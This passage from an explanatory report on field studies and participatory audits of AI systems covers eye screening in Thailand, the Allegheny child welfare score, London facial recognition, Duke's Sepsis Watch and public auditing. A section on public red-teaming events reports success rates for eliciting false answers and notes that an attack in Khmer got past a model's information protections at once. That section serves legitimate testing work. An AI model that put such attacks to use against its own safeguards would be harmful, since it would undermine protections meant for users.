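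Ye was most surprised by a contrast in how people described their experience. They mentioned momentum and new abilities when they talked about individual moments with the tools, but some felt busier and less able to disconnect when they reflected on their work as a whole. A satisfaction survey after each prompt would have recorded mainly the enthusiasm. Landymore's *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI* quotes one employee who had expected to save time and work less, but concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more."

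The researchers explain the intensification as a cycle. AI speeds up some tasks, which raises expectations of speed, so people rely on AI more and attempt a wider range of work. The evidence for the parts of this cycle is stronger than the evidence for the whole. An observer can see a designer writing code or an engineer correcting it. But an observer at one company can't tell how much people would have worked without AI, and a product launch or a fear of layoffs could also make them busier. The warnings about burnout and poor judgement are predictions of where the strain could lead.

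### Looking for cases that contradict the account

Critics often object that ethnographers find what they expect and choose vivid quotations to support it. To guard against this, researchers can write down their expectations before the fieldwork and note when and why they change. A colleague can also try to build a different explanation from the same notes. The most useful precaution is to look for people who don't fit the emerging explanation. In a study like the Berkeley one, these would include heavy users of AI who still go home on time, and people who hardly use it but have become just as busy. If the second group is large, AI probably isn't the main cause.

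An evaluator can look for cases that don't fit the pattern at the same site, where it is easier to rule out other differences, or at another site, which is a harder test of the account. A researcher who has found no exceptions after several months has probably stopped looking for them. The evaluator should also report how many people fit the pattern and how many didn't. Ranganathan and Ye write that "many workers" felt more pressure than before, which is harder to assess than a count would be.

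Other evidence is consistent with their finding but can't confirm it. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that ActivTrak, which sells workplace-monitoring software, analysed 9,140 workers and found that AI users had longer workdays, by up to 90 minutes. But busy people may be more likely to turn to AI, and ActivTrak measured the span of the workday, which may include long breaks. Willison (2026), a software developer, recognised the effect from his own work, where an hour or two on parallel projects with AI uses up most of his mental energy for the day. His experience makes the finding more plausible for keen users like him.

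The Berkeley study covers one company in one industry. The researchers interviewed about a fifth of the company's 200 workers, although ITPro describes them as having followed 200. AI use was voluntary, and the researchers trace the intensification of work to employees' own initiative. Where managers require AI, people might work harder without the excitement, or might use it as little as they can. The researchers also described their work as in progress when they published, so their categories and conclusions may change. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses a workplace field study with the same findings and classes it as contextual knowledge, which can help leaders manage AI locally but is not systematic evidence across organisations.

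### Returning the findings and deciding when to stop

Participants can correct mistakes in a draft and say whether they recognise themselves in it. The researcher can show it to them individually, which makes it easier to disagree, or in a group, where one person's objection may prompt another's. Participants should see it before their managers do, so that they can point out passages that would identify them. They may ask the researcher to remove something true but embarrassing. A sensible rule is to correct facts, protect identities and report disagreements over interpretation without giving anyone a veto. If R. and M. both said that a stock apology was just bad style, the researcher would have to reconsider the guess about repairs or explain what supports it. If everyone approves the draft without comment, the draft may be too bland, or people may not feel free to object.

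Reporting findings early can improve the system, but it also changes what the researcher is studying. At Duke, feedback from a small group of nurses after a month led to a handful of workflow changes, and the team launched a new version of the interface two months into the pilot. An evaluator should record when such changes happen and avoid combining observations from before and after them.

The fieldwork can end on a fixed date or when new observations no longer change the account, which researchers call saturation. A fixed date suits a host that has to make a decision, while waiting for saturation gives better grounds for confidence. But a researcher can reach saturation just by talking to similar people. Spending a few days with someone different before stopping, such as a night-shift worker or a person who has given up on the system, can help check for this. If those days produce new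 labels or overturn an old one, it is too soon to stop.

Critics argue that ethnographers will always describe a system that no longer exists, because developers release new models every few weeks and a study can take eight months. The objection is strongest for findings that depend on the model, such as how often engineers have to correct AI-written code. Findings about who checks whose work, or whether writing a prompt at lunch counts as work, depend more on the organisation and may last longer. New kinds of system can still change these findings, and agents that work unattended probably do. To limit the problem, the evaluator can record the model version with each observation, give the host interim reports, and return for a few days after a major release to follow the same kinds of case again.

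Evaluators can also run short studies. A week on site may be enough to find repair work, unused features and a few useful complaints, and designers have long used brief fieldwork to get a general sense of a setting. Short studies are less suited to detecting effects that build up slowly. Some employees in the Berkeley study noticed only in retrospect that their breaks had stopped being restful, and a researcher who left after the first week might have recorded only their excitement.

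## What observers found in clinics, child welfare offices and police deployments

Google's eye-screening software, a child welfare risk score in Pennsylvania and the London police's facial recognition cameras all had favourable technical results, but researchers who watched people work with them reached different conclusions. At Duke's hospital, observers found that a system worked well, largely because nurses worked to get doctors to accept it.

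### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if nobody treats it in time. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google's software was meant to give a result within minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

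*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The algorithm caught about 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with about 74% for the graders. But the researchers used only images clear enough to grade, so the comparison couldn't show how often a busy clinic would take a photograph that the software couldn't use.

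For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed screenings and interviewed nurses across eleven clinics. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Its developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong diagnoses. Pupils contract in bright light, which makes the photographs worse, but only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease in the picture.

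The software also needed an internet connection. Where the connection was slow, each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and patients who had queued since six in the morning complained. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

Most nurses told Beede and colleagues that they could recognise retinopathy but were less sure how serious it was, so the software could have helped them decide whom to refer. But some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study, because an immediate referral could mean a long journey and a lost day's work. If nurses steer away the people who would find a referral hardest, a study of those who remain will overstate how well the service suits patients as a whole.

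Google paid for the fieldwork. According to its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the team changed the protocol in response, so that eye specialists reviewed unusable images alongside the patient's medical records instead of referring every such patient automatically. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* later reported on 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. The observers had not disputed the software's accuracy. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines eye disease, poor eyesight and unusable photographs, so it doesn't show how many people travelled to a hospital because the room was too bright for a usable photograph.

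### Call screeners and the Allegheny score

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate the family. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The score estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The county hoped the tool would make decisions more consistent and less dependent on one person's impression of a phone call.

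*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) mentions two precautions the county took, an ethical analysis by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill before the launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. It also describes the main worry about such tools, which is that they could disadvantage poor families and communities of color simply because governments hold more data on them.

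Researchers then combined the county's records with visits to the office, where they watched call screeners at work and asked about their decisions. They estimated that following the tool alone would have led the county to investigate Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. When workers made the decisions with the tool, the gap was 9 points. The researchers attributed the smaller gap to the workers, who looked at the whole situation and allowed for things the tool couldn't take into account, such as what the caller had said.

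County officials called the comparison hypothetical because workers could always override the score. In April 2022, the county sent the researchers an updated dataset and new instructions for preparing it. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis and reached the same main conclusion, though some minor results changed. The county was right that nobody had ever used the tool alone, but the estimate is still useful because it indicates what might happen if tired or inexperienced workers began to defer to the score.

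*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) seems to contradict the idea that workers corrected a racial bias. It found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the score differed by race. But overrides can narrow a racial gap even if workers pay no attention to race. Suppose they reject a share *a* of the tool's recommendations to investigate and a share *b* of its recommendations not to, for Black and white children alike. If *g* is the gap the tool would produce alone, the gap after the overrides is

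$$(1 - a - b)\,g$$

If both shares were 30%, a gap of 20 points would shrink to 8. Workers who overrode the score at random would therefore have reduced the disparity about as much as the real workers did, so the smaller gap alone is weak evidence of good judgement.

Better evidence comes from a technical fault that caused the tool to show some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), which reviews the Allegheny research, reports that call screeners received minimal information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a collaborative "game" of learning how it behaved. A log of overrides would show that they disagreed with the tool, but not that they were still trying to understand it.

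In a field experiment elsewhere, *Better Together?* (2025) compared decisions by child protection workers who could see a risk score with decisions by workers who couldn't. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children, though the sample included few Black children. This doesn't conflict with the Allegheny finding, which came from comparing the tool alone with workers who used it. Workers can correct some of a score's errors and also use the score to correct some of their own.

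None of these studies establishes that a smaller gap made children safer. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also traumatise a family that has done nothing wrong. Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022, while Allegheny County kept its own.

### Two error rates for the same London cameras

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. Pete Fussey, a sociologist, watched officers in the control room and on the street and attended their briefings. Daragh Murray led the legal analysis.

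The software gave each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1 and alerted officers if the score reached 0.55. Officers in the control room compared the two pictures. If they found the match credible, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and checked their identity.

Fussey and Murray analysed 42 alerts from six deployments. Officers rejected 16 of them and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 8 were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported the 8 correct matches out of 42 alerts as 81% inaccuracy. For the same deployments, the Met preferred to divide errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1%.

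| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that an identity check confirmed | 8 of 42 | 19% |
| Alerts that officers rejected after comparing the pictures | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| People stopped and checked who were the wrong person | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Errors as a share of all faces scanned | The Met's figure | 0.1% |

The 81% figure counts every unconfirmed alert as a mistake. Fussey and Murray were more careful, because nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected or the four people they lost track of. The true share of false alerts could therefore be from 33% (14 of 42) to 81% (34 of 42).

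The gap between either of these figures and 0.1% comes from the denominator:

$$\frac{\text{false alerts}}{\text{all alerts}} = \frac{\text{false alerts}}{\text{faces scanned}} \times \frac{\text{faces scanned}}{\text{all alerts}}$$

Cameras scan thousands of faces for every alert, so a low error rate can still mean that most alerts are wrong. If 30,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist, software that recognises 7 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will produce 37 alerts, 30 of them wrong. The police can truthfully report an error rate of 0.1%, and a critic can just as truthfully report that 81% of the alerts were wrong.

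The police's rate per face measures how likely the cameras are to pick out a passing shopper by mistake. It doesn't help an officer who has just received an alert and needs to know how likely that alert is to be wrong. For the people officers stopped in these trials, the best estimate of that likelihood is 64%, though it comes from only 22 stops.

The Met chose not to comment on a draft of the report. After publication, a senior officer, Duncan Ball, complained of its "negative and unbalanced tone" and said the deployments had found wanted offenders. Thompson said the Met had commissioned the report, but Fussey and Murray say their funding came from outside the force.

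### How officers treated an alert

Officers were rightly told at every briefing that an alert was not enough to confirm someone's identity, but at one briefing an officer also said that the technology was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. Officers rejected no alerts until midway through the third deployment that Fussey observed, after which they became more sceptical.

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", which had several causes. When officers stood close to the cameras, a person who triggered an alert reached them within seconds, so the control room had almost no time to decide. Sometimes officers radioed a description while they were still discussing the match, and each time a colleague tried to stop the person. During the last deployment, officers in the van adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed. Equipment failures also contributed.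 When the radio and tablets stopped working in Soho, one officer left the van and chased the wrong man on foot.

Handheld devices were supposed to provide a second check by letting officers on the street compare the pictures with the person in front of them. In practice, these officers never rejected a decision to stop someone, but they often overruled a decision not to. During the last deployment, they made the decisive choice at least five times and were right twice.

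One of their three mistakes involved a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street before the control room had finished assessing the alert. Colleagues there later judged the match not credible. He appears in the Met's figures as one error among thousands of faces. One of the researchers saw that he was distressed, and a woman in the street shouted at the officers for treating a child this way.

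### The cameras in 2026

The technology has improved on both measures since these trials. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that between September 2024 and September 2025 the cameras scanned more than three million faces, produced ten false alerts and led to 962 arrests. This is an error rate of 0.0003% per face. If each arrest followed a correct alert, false alerts made up at most about 1% of all alerts. Officers spoke to six of the ten misidentified people for less than five minutes each and didn't stop the other four.

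That estimate depends on the Met having identified every false alert. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, says that during earlier deployments it saw people trigger alerts without officers stopping them, and that the police sometimes recorded these matches as correct anyway.

The false alert rate per face can still mislead, because it doesn't measure how many people the cameras correctly identify. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) describes a pilot in which the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false. The pilot's rate was 0.0003%, the same as in the year that produced 962 arrests, even though the pilot found nobody.

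The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 5% of the time, but if a quarter were, the figure would be about 0.04%.

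Laboratory tests have been more favourable. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the Met's software for accuracy and for differences between demographic groups. Sims reports in *Security Matters* that the laboratory found settings with no statistically significant difference between groups, and that the software correctly matched 89% of people at a threshold of 0.6. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since tested a different police algorithm, using images collected for the Met study in 2022. Such tests can compare algorithms fairly, but they don't cover how officers decide whether to act on a match.

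Fussey and Murray thought a court might well have found the original trials unlawful, partly because no law explicitly authorised them. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its policy left officers too much discretion. The Met won a similar case in April 2026, when judges found that its policy adequately limited where and how it could use the cameras, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, had been misidentified in 2024, and officers had not accepted his bank cards and passport as proof of identity. He plans to appeal.

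The judges assessed a policy that had changed since the trials of 2016 to 2019, so their ruling doesn't settle whether those trials were lawful. According to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*, the Met stopped allowing broad categories such as "victims" and "associates" on its watchlists in September 2024, after the legal action began. The ruling also leaves room for a properly evidenced claim of racial discrimination, because the judges said the claimants' lawyers had only "faintly asserted" discrimination in this case.

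Meanwhile, the police are expanding their use of the cameras. Clarke, in *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition*, reports a government plan to increase the number of camera vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a six-month pilot of lamppost cameras in Croydon. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and the pilot led to 173 arrests. The Met plans to put similar cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year.

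### How nurses made Sepsis Watch work at Duke

The Duke team trained Sepsis Watch on 50,000 patient records. Elish studied its use by observing two hospital departments for about 15 hours and interviewing clinicians, administrators and technologists for 20 hours. Much of what she learned was about the nurses' phone calls to doctors.

Doctors sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse Dina Sarro explains that she had no good answer when doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient, because the warning came from an algorithm. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* describes how the nurses worked around this. They learned the doctors' schedules and called when a doctor was likely to be receptive. They also grouped several patients into one call so that doctors wouldn't see them as a constant interruption.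 Elish and Watkins found that this work took an emotional toll on the nurses.

Treatment improved after Sepsis Watch launched. US hospitals report how often they complete a standard set of steps for sepsis patients, such as giving antibiotics, within set times. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* gives a completion rate of 28% from 2016 until the third quarter of 2018, and 63% over the next two quarters. There was no comparison group, and because the 28% is an average over almost three years, the rate could already have been rising before the launch. The software also tracked the treatment steps, so the checklist may have helped as much as the prediction. The figures are consistent with a system that fitted in well, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm and how much from the nurses, and a hospital that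 bought only the software might not get the same result.

### What a better trial could have caught

A well-designed trial could have found many of these problems without an observer. In Thailand, it would have counted every photograph, including the unusable ones, and timed the uploads. In Allegheny, researchers estimated the racial gap from records the county already held.

The Met could also have used its own data to reduce false matches. Fussey and Murray list the similarity scores for the Soho and Romford alerts. Officers checked the identity of 17 of the people flagged, and nine were the wrong person. All nine of those alerts scored 0.60 or less, including the schoolboy's, which scored 0.56. A threshold just above 0.60 would have removed all nine, along with two of the eight correct matches. Seventeen alerts are too few to set a threshold for a whole city, but they are enough to justify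 reviewing the Met's threshold of 0.55.

The handheld devices also displayed possible matches below the threshold, but someone on the street would still have had to notice this. An analyst who knew only the official setting would have assumed that officers never saw those matches. Similarly, patients whom a Thai nurse talked out of joining a study don't appear in its results. One of the Met's correct matches in Soho looks like a success in the records, but an officer had left the van to make the stop while a colleague was concluding that the match was probably wrong. Once an observer has noticed such things, researchers can count them in a later trial, for instance by recording how many eligible patients decline and who advised them to.

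The Met put up signs so that people could avoid the cameras by taking another route, which in one place added 18 minutes to the walk. In research, people are entitled to decline to take part, and turning away is a way of declining. Some officers treated it as grounds for suspicion, and in Romford one photographed a person who had avoided the cameras, which led to an arrest. A count of people who turned away would be the same on either interpretation, so someone had to see how officers reacted to find out that the police were treating a refusal as a reason to investigate.

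## Participatory audits

An audit should produce findings that are harder to dismiss than Fussey and Murray's report was for the Metropolitan Police. The auditor compares a system with a standard that the system's makers can't adjust to suit the results, such as a discrimination law or their own public claims. The auditor also keeps a record that others can check and identifies who must answer for what it contains. In *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023), Lam, Pandit and colleagues describe accountability as the shared goal of financial, social-science and algorithm audits.

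In a participatory audit, affected people help choose what to examine, gather evidence or judge it. The idea is older than AI. Social scientists developed audit studies to measure discrimination in areas such as housing and employment, often working with the communities concerned. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) draw on scholars who argue that these studies later drifted from their original goals, and see similar tensions in audits of algorithms.

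### Stages of an audit and degrees of participation

An audit has five main stages. The auditor first sets the scope by deciding which system to examine, which possible faults to look for and which standard to apply. The auditor then gets access to whatever the tests require, such as accounts, records or code, and gathers evidence. The last two stages are judging whether the evidence shows a breach of the standard and seeking a remedy from whoever is responsible.

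Affected people can have a different degree of power at each stage. If an organiser consults them, it asks for their views but remains free to ignore them. If they collaborate, they and the organiser have to agree. If they decide, their choice binds the organiser. For the railway that wants software to rank job applicants, the degrees would look like this:

| Stage | Applicants are consulted | Applicants collaborate | Applicants decide |
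|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | They comment on a list of possible faults | They draw up the list with the auditor | They choose what the audit examines |
| Access | They say which records they think matter | They supply their own applications and help request other records | They can require the railway to release records |
| Evidence | They describe their experiences | They design test applications with the auditor | They direct the tests and can order more |
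| Judgement | They comment on draft findings | They agree a verdict with the auditor and record any dissent | They determine whether the software passes |
| Remedy | They suggest changes | They design the changes with the railway | They can require a change or stop the software's use |

If applicants decide everything except the remedy, they could fail the software and the railway could still go on using it. Participants rarely get even that much control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that most participatory AI projects consult people on particular details rather than let them make the main design decisions. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that outsiders mainly took part in testing prototypes (42%) or usability (41%). By then, developers have already made many of the choices that applicants might want to question.

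*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses another scheme, which divides the work into seven stages, and notes that it doesn't explicitly include debate or updates to the AI. Both matter when people disagree about a verdict, or when a developer changes the system after the audit.

### Everyday auditing by users

Users sometimes start an audit without anyone organising it. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour while using a system and investigated it. It divides the process into four phases: someone notices a problem, tells others, forms and tests explanations alone or with them, and seeks a remedy. Many cases end before the last phase. Shen and colleagues started from prominent cases and searched news and social media for more, so their collection can't show how often such audits succeed.

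In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only the user, who had lighter skin. He swapped their positions in the picture, and the preview still showed only him. Another user put the US politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that this was because McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue, so the second user swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again. Others varied the background and contrast, or used cartoon characters and dogs.

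Twitter had said it tested the software for bias before using it. After the audit drew press coverage, the company promised to rely less on automated cropping and give users more control.

These tests ruled out some explanations, but people are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one, so a thread of examples can't show how large a bias is. To measure it, an auditor could choose 100 unrelated pairs of faces in advance and report every result. If the software favoured neither group, the chance that it would pick the lighter-skinned person at least 60 times is

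$$\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.028$$

or about 3%. Shen and colleagues call this kind of work comparison-based auditing. They contrast it with instance-based auditing, where one example is enough. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", nobody needed to know how often it mislabelled white people.

Users can also recognise faults that specialists didn't think to look for. One product team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system, then learned after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The error is obvious to people who worship in a mosque or synagogue, but a test for gender and racial bias wouldn't cover it.

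Access to evidence made a large difference in two other cases. Some Booking.com guests gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category, and the site calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. They knew what they had entered and could see the result, so the fault was easy to demonstrate. The company later lowered the minimum to 1, probably as an indirect result of the complaints. Some business owners suspected Yelp of hiding their good reviews because they wouldn't buy advertising. They could see reviews disappear, but couldn't see why. They and others filed almost 700 lawsuits, none of which succeeded.

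The audits Shen and colleagues examined lacked a good way to combine findings, and researchers have since built tools to help. With *WeAudit* (2025), users explore prompts for an AI system, inspect the outputs, reflect on possible harms and report them, moving between individual work and discussion. IndieLabel, which *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) cites as another example, helps users audit software that detects toxic comments. A user labels a small sample of comments, and the tool estimates how that person would label many more and shows where the software disagrees.

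In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) add AI agents to each step. The agents suggest prompts, point out possible failures, draft the user's report and combine the findings for the developer's staff. This could save people a lot of work. But a user who sees a list of failures first may not think of others, and an AI-drafted report may replace the user's own explanation of why an output was offensive. An auditor could check for this by asking half the users to write down their own concerns before they see any suggestions.

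### Lam and colleagues' sociotechnical audit

Lam and colleagues define a sociotechnical audit as an audit of a system combined with an audit of its users. Auditors vary the system's inputs and observe its outputs, and they also vary what the system shows people and observe how they respond. Lam and colleagues built a browser extension called Intervenr and used it to test the advertising industry's premise that personalised adverts work better.

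In the first week, the extension recorded each participant's adverts. In the second, the researchers paired participants at random and replaced each person's adverts with ones aimed at their partner. This disrupted the personalisation but kept the adverts realistic. After each week, participants completed a survey, rating from 1 to 7 their interest in the adverts and how far they felt the adverts represented them. Both surveys included some of the partner's adverts, so the researchers could compare reactions before and after the swap.

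Of 402 people who set up the extension, 244 finished the study. Average interest was 3.89 for people's own adverts in the first week and 2.74 for their partner's in the second. The average for feeling represented fell from 4.10 to 2.77. The fall appeared larger for women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, so they might lose more if personalisation were removed.

Lam and colleagues also concluded that people got used to their partner's adverts, because interest in those adverts was about 17% higher in the second survey. They suggest that familiarity may explain much of the apparent advantage of personalised advertising. The evidence for this is weaker. They describe the increase as more than one point on the scale, but 17% of a rating near 3 is about half a point. In their main statistical model, the study phase had no significant effect on interest or on feeling represented.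 Everyone also swapped adverts in the second week, so there was no comparison group that kept its own adverts to show whether answering the same questions twice changed people's ratings.

Participants consented, received payment and could inspect and delete their data, which 62 of them did. But the researchers chose the question, the measures and the intervention. An audit can be sociotechnical without being very participatory if it treats users as test subjects. Lam and colleagues want future tools to let users lead audits. Participants in this study might have asked to compare personalised adverts with none at all, which the researchers suggest for later work.

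### Public red-teaming events

Red teaming, the attempt to make a system fail, can also be open to the public. The largest public event at that point took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, people tested language models from eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. One of the organisers flew in 220 students from 18 states to take part.

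ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that participants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. Judges accepted 76% of attempts to produce faulty mathematics, 61% of those to produce false geography and 45% of those to produce false legal information. These percentages are shares of submitted attempts, not the models' overall error rates. Participants held more than six conversations for every submission and presumably submitted the ones they thought had worked. The organisers also set the challenges, as in NIST's ARIA pilot.

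The following year's event was closer to an audit. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant's account, explains that people looked for flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how it performs. The card gave them a standard to hold the developer to. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme decided whether the documentation should change and paid for successful reports. Someone therefore had to respond to the reports, but the developer was judging complaints about its own model and could resolve them by describing the flaws more accurately, without fixing them.

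In Singapore, participants had more influence over the standard. In November 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, invited experts in language, culture and AI from nine Asian countries to test four models for harmful stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, the experts helped draw up each country's three main bias concerns before the event. The summary also recommends consulting people on what counts as harmful, so that the threshold matches local expectations. The experts produced over 1,000 successful prompts in English and regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, and more than 300 people took part in a later online round.

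A second Singapore challenge tested whether models would protect information. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) compares a successful attack in English, which took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, with one in Khmer that worked immediately with a single technique. IMDA suggests that models may understand less of what a request means in languages with less training data. One comparison can't show how much weaker the protection is, but someone who tested only in English would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

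### The UK's participatory auditing project

The Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies project (PHAWM) began in May 2024 with £3.5 million in funding. It involves seven UK universities and 28 partner organisations. In February 2026, it released a free tool for people who know little about AI.

The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes a four-stage process. An "instigator", such as a hospital considering new software, describes the system in plain language and invites users and others it would affect to take part. Each participant identifies possible benefits and harms, chooses how to measure them, and passes or fails the system on their own criteria. The instigator collects the results and can use them to draw up an action plan.

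The announcement describes workshops with health and heritage organisations but reports no findings from a completed audit. It therefore can't show whether the tool reveals faults that specialists miss, or whether any organisation has changed its plans because of a fail.

Letting each participant set a pass mark gives them real power over the judgement, but the instigator still has to combine the verdicts. Suppose nine patients pass an appointment system and one deaf patient fails it because it confirms bookings only by phone. Reporting a 90% pass rate would hide that failure, which is the most useful finding. The instigator also chooses whom to invite and what to do afterwards. The project's methodology paper, *Creating an effective methodology for end-user engagement in AI auditing* (2026), lists assurance, or trust, as one aim of an audit, alongside identifying harms and checking that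 a model behaves as expected. These aims can conflict, since an organisation that wants reassurance may invite people likely to provide it.

### Criticisms and replies

Mona Sloane and colleagues popularised the term "participation washing" for participation that makes a project look fair without giving people power over it. Auditors interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) raised the same concern, along with exploitation and tokenism. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, accept that organisations can co-opt participation, but think it can help marginalised groups if organisers consider who should mainly benefit. The criticism is strongest when participants can influence only the wording of a report, and much weaker when they can publish a verdict the organisation didn't want.

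Participants may also do valuable work without pay, as Twitter's users did when they tested the company's software in their own time. Lam and colleagues paid $10 for setting up the extension and $10 for each survey, which worked out to at least $40 an hour for active work. Based on how many people completed each step, these payments come to about $9,650, so fair payment can fit within a research budget. Bounties cost the organiser less, but someone who searches carefully and finds no fault earns nothing. Shen and colleagues warn that rewards could also weaken people's own reasons for taking part.

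Outsiders usually can't see a company's data or code, as Yelp's critics found. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) discusses cooperative audits as a possible solution. In these audits, a company gives an auditor special access under rules that protect the auditor's independence. Lam and colleagues note that they remain contentious because they may compromise impartiality. One safeguard would be to publish the access agreement before the tests begin, including any right the company has to delay or remove findings.

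Volunteers rarely represent everyone affected. People who attend a hacking conference differ from most chatbot users, and what gets tested can depend on what attracts attention. In 2019, a Twitter user pointed out that the same cropping software had cut off two women's heads in a picture while keeping two men's, but few people joined in and the complaint had little effect. Even one person can establish that a fault exists, but estimating how common it is requires a representative sample. If volunteers find no faults, that doesn't show the system is safe for people unlike them. Hiring online workers doesn't necessarily help, because they may not know the setting either.

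The most serious problem is that often nobody has to act on the findings. An organisation that faces neither publicity nor a legal duty can listen to people's views and then do nothing. *AI auditing* (2024) found that academic audits had less impact than many by journalists, civil society, government and industry, and seldom dealt with communicating results or organising a collective response. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) adds that few approaches to AI harm give affected people a say in how to repair it. Publicity can be enough to prompt changes. After researchers published an audit of racial and gender bias in facial analysis software, a follow-up found that the companies named in the original audit had built less biased products. The law can also help. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) explains that independent audits can check the official audit reports that the EU's Digital Services Act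 requires of very large platforms.

### How to tell an audit from a consultation

A consultation can be useful, but organisers shouldn't present it as an audit. Readers can check the published record for the following evidence.

1. **A question the participants added.** If the audit examined only what the organiser had planned to examine, participants probably had no real say in its scope.
2. **Access to the evidence.** Participants should have seen the system's outputs or records, with private details removed, and not just the organiser's summary.
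3. **A verdict from the participants.** The report should give their reasons and any dissent, and explain what happened when they disagreed with the organiser.
4. **A named person who must reply.** That person should have a deadline and should give reasons for rejecting a finding.
5. **Freedom to publish.** Participants should be able to report what they found even if the organiser stops the audit.
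6. **A test after the repair.** Google announced in 2020 that it had fixed gender bias in its translation software, but users found the problem again in other languages the following year. The people who reported a fault should be able to check whether it has gone.

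## Evaluation by criteria a community sets

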